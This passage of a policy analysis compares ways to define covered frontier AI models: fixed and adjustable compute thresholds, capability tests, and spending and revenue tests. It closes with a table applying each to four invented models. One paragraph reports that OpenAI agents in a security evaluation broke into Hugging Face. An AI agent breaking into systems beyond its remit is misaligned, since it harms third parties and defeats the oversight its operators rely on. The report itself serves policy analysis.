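On current estimates, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not have blocked any known model, so it would roughly freeze the size of the largest runs. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would rule out training even DeepSeek-V3 again, since that model took more than three times as much compute.

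Efficiency gains weaken both the 10^26 and 10^27 thresholds, but the higher one leaves developers much more compute to work with. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and Anthropic's newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it still takes about 10^26. A company obeying a 10^27 ceiling would then have about ten times the compute it needed to match Fable 5, even before any later improvements in methods.

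### Which models a 10^27 line would release

Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would follow the growth of the largest training runs but ignore efficiency gains. If algorithmic efficiency has improved 3× a year since October 2023, a model trained with just under 10^27 FLOP has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms, 300 times the original threshold. A legislator concerned about a fixed level of danger would need a very good reason to exempt such a model.

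The best reason to raise the threshold to 10^27 is that it would play a role similar to that of 10^26 in 2023. The original threshold was about five times the largest known run at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 (an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations), and was apparently meant for the next generation of models. Five times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is 4.7 × 10^27, so a threshold of 10^27 would be closer to today's frontier than 10^26 was to the frontier in 2023. If Congress were writing its first reporting rule and knew nothing about existing models, 10^27 would be a defensible choice.

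But regulators now know a good deal about existing models. Current estimates put every model with a figure in Epoch AI's database below 10^27 FLOP, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4 and Grok 3. The seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so raising the threshold would mainly benefit some of the richest companies in the world. They would have no obligations under a 10^27 definition until they trained a model above that threshold.

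Anthropic may soon train a model with more than 10^27 operations. Nesov guesses that its next large pre-training run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. A 10^27 threshold might then cover that model but none of the Claude models released before it, some of which have serious offensive cyber ability.

It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra falls below the proposed 10^27 threshold. An outside estimate puts its training compute at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but that could easily be wrong by more than 6 percent. The European Commission accepts errors of 30 percent even from developers with full records. A developer that close to a threshold could also shorten its run slightly to stay below it and lose almost no capability. Every threshold has this problem, but at 10^27 it would affect the largest known model, while at 10^26 it affects smaller ones.

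The existing threshold may already be too high to capture some of what lawmakers want to know. OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that METR investigated. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside regulation. If a 10^26 rule can fail to cover a break-in by a leading company's agents, a 10^27 rule would leave out more such cases.

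### What compliance costs, and who pays

Sacks and Maldonado are right that fixed costs weigh more on small firms, but neither EconoTimes' summary of Sacks's argument nor Maldonado's commentary gives a dollar figure for compliance costs. The price of a training run at least gives a sense of scale. If chips have become 1.5 times as cost-effective each year since Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates, the computing for one run now costs about $2.6 million at 10^25 operations, $26 million at 10^26 and $260 million at 10^27.

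Suppose a developer employs ten people on compliance at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. That is more than the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, about a ninth of the cost of a 10^26 run, and about 1 percent of the cost of a 10^27 run. Compliance could therefore be a heavy burden for a small company just above 10^25. Raising the American threshold would instead exempt companies between 10^26 and 10^27, which can mostly afford to comply.

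Sacks is also partly right to say "eventually." If chips keep improving at the same rate, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run will cost about half a million dollars by the end of 2030, which many start-ups could afford. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the next two years is more modest, with 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. That is about twice the number above 10^26, but far too few to include most of Silicon Valley.

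A low threshold could more realistically reach small firms through fine-tuning. Many start-ups adapt a model that someone else has released instead of training a large one from scratch. Kimi K3, for example, took more than 10^25 operations to train. If a law with a 10^25 threshold added the compute from Moonshot's original training run to the compute used for fine-tuning, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting K3 could count as a frontier developer. Lawmakers can avoid this by counting only the compute that the company itself used, and they should do so before considering a tenfold change in the threshold.

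### Revenue and spending tests

American legislators have mostly protected small companies by adding financial tests. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists changes made to answer opponents, including raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and neither change altered the compute threshold.

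A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 has only the lighter duties under California and New York law. The FRONTIER Act would treat it similarly, because its "large" category starts at $50 million in revenue. Supporters of raising the line to 10^27 say it would help small firms, but it would free the start-up only from these lighter duties while freeing OpenAI or Google from much heavier ones.

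Some federal and state proposals go further to exempt small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft includes a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", the category with lighter duties under state law. This exemption matters because the draft's penalties reach $1 million a day. The $1 billion spending test in California's SB 27 exempts all but the largest developers.

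Revenue is an imperfect measure of which companies can afford to comply, because a company may raise billions before it sells much. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists alternatives alongside its adjustable 10^26 FLOP line, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in annual research spending and more than 500 employees working on AI. Tests like these distinguish well-funded laboratories from small start-ups better than training compute does, particularly now that an efficient laboratory can train leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

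The argument about small firms is much stronger in Europe. The EU's safety duties for systemic-risk models have no revenue test, so a young company with a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations must meet all of them unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would relieve that company, but it would also remove the presumption for Kimi K3, and probably for K3.1 Pro and many Claude models. The European Commission would then have to designate those models one by one to keep them under the duties. A financial test for the most expensive duties would help the young company while keeping the presumption for those models.

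### Heavier duties and the timing of a change

The right threshold also depends on what the law requires above it. Anthropic's draft shows that a low threshold doesn't guarantee a strict law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft requires outside evaluations but lets evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, despite its good provisions on security and automated AI research. A start-up might well prefer a lenient law at 10^25 to a strict one at 10^26.

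California is moving toward heavier duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopts these recommendations, developers above the line will have to do much more than file a few documents, and misclassification will do more damage. That strengthens the case for reserving the most demanding rules for a smaller group, though the state could still receive basic reports from everyone else.

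If the aim is to keep the list short, the growth of the largest runs suggests roughly when to raise the line. At present, 10^26 is about a tenth of the largest known run. The same would be true of 10^27 once somebody had trained a model with 10^28 operations. Projecting from GPT-6 Astra, that would happen in early 2028 if the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or in early 2031 if they grew 1.7× a year, as they have since Grok 4. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its line could be useful by then. Raising it to 10^27 in December 2026 would leave American regulators with no reports on any model known to exist.

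## Definitions that adjust as efficiency improves

A legislature that sets a fixed compute threshold will eventually have to change it. It can prepare by delegating the power to change the threshold, or by defining covered models with a measure that adjusts without further legislation, such as the size of the largest training run or a score on a test.

### Who can change the number, and how often

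Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" that threshold, along with the revenue and spending thresholds, and must review them at least once every two years, determine "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

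The criteria don't suit this power. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the line, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations now presented catastrophic risk, he or she could publish the finding, but only Congress could lower the line.

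A mistaken increase would also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the line to 10^27 in 2028, and a year later a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations turned out to give serious help with a biological weapon. The Under Secretary would have no express power to lower the line back to 10^26. A lawyer could argue that the duty to set the right level implies a power to lower it, but that argument is weaker than it used to be. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and it advises Congress to give agencies explicit authority to update definitions.

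A one-way power addresses the common fear that a regulator will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, but Arnold and Bernardo suggest a better safeguard, a clause stating the law's purpose and the limits on future updates. The clause could restrict updates to models that are the most advanced in some field or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. An official could then lower the threshold on good evidence but could not use the power to regulate every small model.

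The wording could still change. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill, H.R. 9925, to July 23. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session and for new language on containing models, after the Hugging Face incident. If the bill isn't law when the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again, and they could then replace "increase" with "adjust".

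The European Commission can already raise or lower its compute threshold. The official text of *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, states that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Delegated acts change non-essential parts of an EU law without the need for a new one. The article gives algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as example reasons for an amendment and lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, but it sets no timetable.

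So far, this flexibility has not changed the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. A power to act "when necessary" is easy to leave unused, particularly when some advisers want a higher threshold and efficiency gains are a reason for a lower one.

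The California Department of Technology must "assess recent evidence and developments" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department then makes recommendations "about whether and how to update" the definitions, but the Legislature decides whether to change them. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives no end date for these reviews.

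The definitions would have been quicker to update under earlier drafts of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that those drafts gave the Attorney General direct power to rewrite them by regulation. Under the final law, if the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature adopts it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds between those dates.

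The aim of the California review may also not suit a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. The department is supposed to keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favors a threshold that rises as the leading models use more compute. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the purposes of the state law allow. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10^27, the department would have to consider recommending the same number, even though better algorithms had made smaller models more dangerous.

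Giving an agency full power to change the threshold doesn't guarantee speed either. Bullock and colleagues note that American rulemaking, with its public notice and comment period, takes from several months to several years, and that White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it will fall about fivefold during the eighteen months that a new threshold might take to come into force.

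The unit of measurement can also go out of date. Bullock and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a way to replace the metric as well as the number. California's yearly review could lead to a new metric, since the Legislature can rewrite the whole definition, but the FRONTIER Act's update power covers only the amounts.

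### Lines that follow the largest run or the best methods

A frontier-relative threshold is a set fraction of the largest training run to date:

T = f × C_max

C_max is the compute used in the largest run so far, and f is a fraction that the legislature chooses. If f is one tenth and GPT-6 Astra is the largest known run, the threshold today would be 9.4 × 10^25 operations.

To tell whether the law covers its model, a developer needs to know its own training compute and C_max, which is usually a competitor's secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting compute figures confidentially and publishing the resulting threshold every few months. If the threshold in force when a run starts applied to the whole run, the developer would know before training whether the law covered its model. Otherwise, a rival could change the model's legal status by finishing a larger run in the meantime.

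This design tends to exempt models whose dangers are already known. While Grok 4 was the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the line was a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25, and the law covered a model trained with 6 × 10^25. GPT-6 Astra's release would have raised the line and exempted that model, even though its capabilities had not changed. If one company then trained a model with 10^28 operations, the line would rise to 10^27 and GPT-6 Astra itself would fall below it.

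A legislature can instead compare models by ability. The Center for Data Innovation points to the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which uses the most advanced models as the benchmark and sets no fixed figure. An efficient model that matched them would meet the definition no matter how little compute it used, but someone would have to test the model's abilities.

Bullock and colleagues describe another version, in which a model counts as "frontier" until regulators understand it. American chemical law already works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances manufactured in the country, and any chemical missing from the list is legally new. This approach suits a law meant to discover unknown dangers, but it works poorly for a law about known ones, since a model could leave the category because regulators had established exactly how dangerous it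 was.

An effective-compute threshold corrects for better methods instead of bigger runs. In ordinary operations, the line is:

T / E

T is the threshold at a reference date, and E is the factor by which efficiency has improved since then. If T is 10^26 operations, the reference date is October 2023 and efficiency improves 3× a year, the adjusted threshold is now 3.3 × 10^24 operations, as calculated earlier.

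The California Senate passed a definition like this in May 2024 as part of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations, or if training used enough compute that the model "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model above that threshold. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

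The performance test would have covered cheaper models as methods improved, but the cost requirement that replaced it would have exempted larger models as chips improved. At the prices estimated earlier for 2026, $100 million buys almost 4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would not now cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26.

If a regulator publishes one value of E for all developers, each can check its status before training. But the value is hard to choose, because the line depends heavily on the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. At the 2.1× a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the line would now be about 10^25 FLOP, three times higher than at 3× a year. One value also can't suit every company, because developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need. A company could calculate its own E from small test runs, as the Beam team does, but it would gain by reporting a low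 figure, and the regulator would need to see its secret methods to check that figure.

Over time, the main error becomes covering too many models. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^23 operations in early 2030. A training run of that size costs about $26,000 at today's prices, so the law would cover many harmless models to be sure of including the dangerous ones.

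### Testing what the model can do

A law that uses a capability test covers any model that reaches a set score on a named evaluation under stated conditions. The conditions have to specify which tools the model may use, how much it may compute while answering, and whether its safeguards are switched on. Otherwise, two honest laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether the law applies.

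Some limits that resemble capability thresholds are easy to administer. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which a laboratory can check directly. No comparable test exists for a model's skill in virology, since its score can rise when somebody writes a better prompt.

Companies still rely on capability tests for their own safety decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, reports that they are the most common type of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. It describes them as a compromise between compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, and a direct limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. Aviation regulators can use risk limits because they have long records of how aircraft fail,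 but no such record exists for AI.

The developer learns a test's result too late for duties that begin before or during training. The test also misses dangers outside its scope and abilities that the testers fail to bring out.

Self-reporting makes these errors worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if finding a dangerous ability creates legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to "widespread null compliance". A capability test therefore needs a separate rule about who must take it, and preferably an outside examiner.

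A fixed passing score also covers more models every year. OpenAI's o3 beat the average virologist in April 2025, so a passing score set at that average would probably cover most leading general models now. If the help those models give is dangerous, the law is working as intended, though the regulator will have more reports to review.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI developers rather than individual models. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. A company would know from its budget whether the law applied to it before it chose which models to train.

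They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and their safety depends on how the bank is run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company also keeps modifying its models, connects them to one another and uses them to build new ones. A rule that applies only to models above a compute line can miss stolen training methods, sabotage by an employee, or a large team of small models working together.

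Covering the company also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers an efficient design and the company uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Under their proposal, the company would regularly report major new capabilities in any of its models.

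A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be fairly easy to stop, since banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal works much less well for small developers. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-level thresholds because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, and they cite DeepSeek as an example. They also object that crude measures, such as the number of employees, could cover a large firm that is only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending avoids that problem but still misses a company that trains cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread well beyond the largest firms, and write that they have no very good answer for models behind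 the frontier. They recommend strengthening critical infrastructure against misuse, which would help no matter who trained the model.

A lower spending threshold would cover more developers. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek-V3's base model reportedly cost $5.576 million to train, slightly more than the single-model minimum. Chips and algorithms have improved since, so repeating that training now should cost less than $5 million.

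Revenue can lag years behind spending, so a revenue test mostly exempts companies that are new.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

Most laws combine several conditions, and they cover fewer models when all the conditions must be met than when any one is enough. The American state laws require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue before the heavier duties apply, so those duties don't apply if either condition is unmet. Under the EU's AI Act, a model can enter the systemic-risk category through the compute presumption, an evaluation of its capabilities, or a decision by the Commission, which may follow an alert from a panel of scientists.

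The most popular proposal is to combine compute with a capability test. Arnold and Bernardo recommend this, and Bommasani and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both consider compute best suited to an initial filter. But if only models above the compute threshold are tested, the law still misses dangerous models below it. To catch those, it has to lower the threshold or cover models of any size based on their test results.

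Arnold and Bernardo also suggest that a developer could leave the scheme after its model had been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk in question. This would help reduce over-inclusion, but a few months without incident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Four models under each definition

Four invented models show how these designs differ. Assume that the law is meant to cover any model that gives expert-level help in virology.

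- **The frontier model** took 2 × 10^27 operations. Its developer, a leading laboratory, spends $20 billion a year on AI research and has $15 billion in revenue. The model passes the virology test.
- **The ordinary model** took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its developer spends $600 million a year and has $300 million in revenue. The model fails the test.
- **The virology model** took 6 × 10^25 operations. It comes from a start-up that spends $150 million a year and has $40 million in revenue. It passes.
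- **The distilled copy** took 5 × 10^24 operations. Another start-up, with a budget of $20 million and almost no revenue, trained it on the frontier model's outputs. It kept enough of the teacher's skill to pass.

A perfect definition would cover every model here except the ordinary one.

| Definition | Frontier model | Ordinary model | Virology model | Distilled copy | When the developer knows |
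|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Before training |
| Line raised to 10^27 under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | No | No | Before training |
| EU AI Act: above 10^25, or high capability, or designation | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes | Possibly | Before training if above 10^25; otherwise later |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes | Yes | No | No | Before training, if the regulator publishes the line |
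| 10^26 in effective compute, at 3× a year since October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Before training, if the regulator publishes the line |
| Virology test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | After training |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No | No | Before training |
| Michigan bill: $100 million a year and $5 million on one model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Before training |
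| Above 10^26, and revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | No | Before training |
| Above 10^26, and passes the test | Yes | No | No | No | After training |
| Above 10^26, or passes the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before training if above 10^26; otherwise after |
| Above 10^24, and passes the test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | After training |

The ordinary model took sixty times as much compute as the distilled copy, so any compute line low enough to include the copy also includes the ordinary model. Moving the line can't fix this, whether an official does it every two years or a formula does it automatically. The frontier-relative and effective-compute designs move the line but leave the models in the same order.

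The frontier-relative line is 2 × 10^26 operations here because the frontier model is the largest run. The ordinary model stays above the line until somebody trains a model with more than 3 × 10^27 operations. It then falls below the line, which is the right result, but for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

The effective-compute definition covers the distilled copy only because of the assumed rate of progress and the reference date. If the rate were 2.6× a year instead of 3×, the line would be slightly above 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the copy would fall below it. Moving the reference date to the middle of 2024 would also exempt the copy, even at 3× a year. A small company's legal duties would depend on a disputed estimate of industry-wide progress, and that estimate doesn't measure the contribution of the teacher model, which is what made the copy capable.

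Under the EU rule, the copy's status depends on how much compute the start-up used to run the teacher, as in the earlier distillation example. If the total compute stayed below 10^25 FLOP, someone would have to evaluate the copy or persuade the Commission to designate it.

The spending tests don't cover the copy because its developer spends too little. At the prices used earlier, training it cost about $1.3 million, well under Michigan's $5 million. If the leading laboratory had made the copy itself, Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would have covered the laboratory and all its work, but a 10^26 line still wouldn't have covered the copy. This advantage matters because large companies often release smaller versions of their best models.

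The virology test alone and the test for every model above 10^24 FLOP both match the perfect answer, but only under favorable assumptions: the test must measure danger well, and the two start-ups must take it honestly. A law that tested only for virology would also miss a model that was dangerous because of its hacking ability.

The 10^24 filter makes the test more practical because it gives the regulator a list of who should have taken it, but the filter would also become less effective over time. If efficiency improves 3× a year, then in about a year and a half, training a model as capable as this one would take only 10^24 operations.

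### What a developer can know before training

Rules based on compute or spending make it clear early whether a model is covered, but they are less accurate about risk than capability tests, which give results late. In the table, every rule that classifies all four cases before training misclassifies at least one.

In its review, the California Department of Technology must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended similar criteria. Arnold and Bernardo wanted to add how closely a measure tracks the risk, but the department's list doesn't include this. The department can still consider risk as part of the law's purposes, but a reviewer who used only the listed criteria would probably keep a compute threshold.

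Legislators can use different definitions for different duties. The duties to notify the regulator and protect a model from theft need to begin before or during training, so compute or spending has to trigger them. Limits on release can wait until the model has been tested. The ordinary model's developer would then file a notice and secure its model, but be exempt from the heavier duties once the test results came in. The two start-ups would have to test before release, because a test is of little use once anyone can download the weights.

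The virology model would still go through training without any legal duty to protect it. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring developers to forecast a model's abilities, as SB 1047's phrase "could reasonably be expected" suggests. Developers already train small models to predict how a large one will perform, and they could test unfinished versions for dangerous skills during training. But forecasts of particular abilities are unreliable, as Hooker pointed out, so some developers would get them wrong in good faith, and lawmakers would have to decide how to treat those developers.
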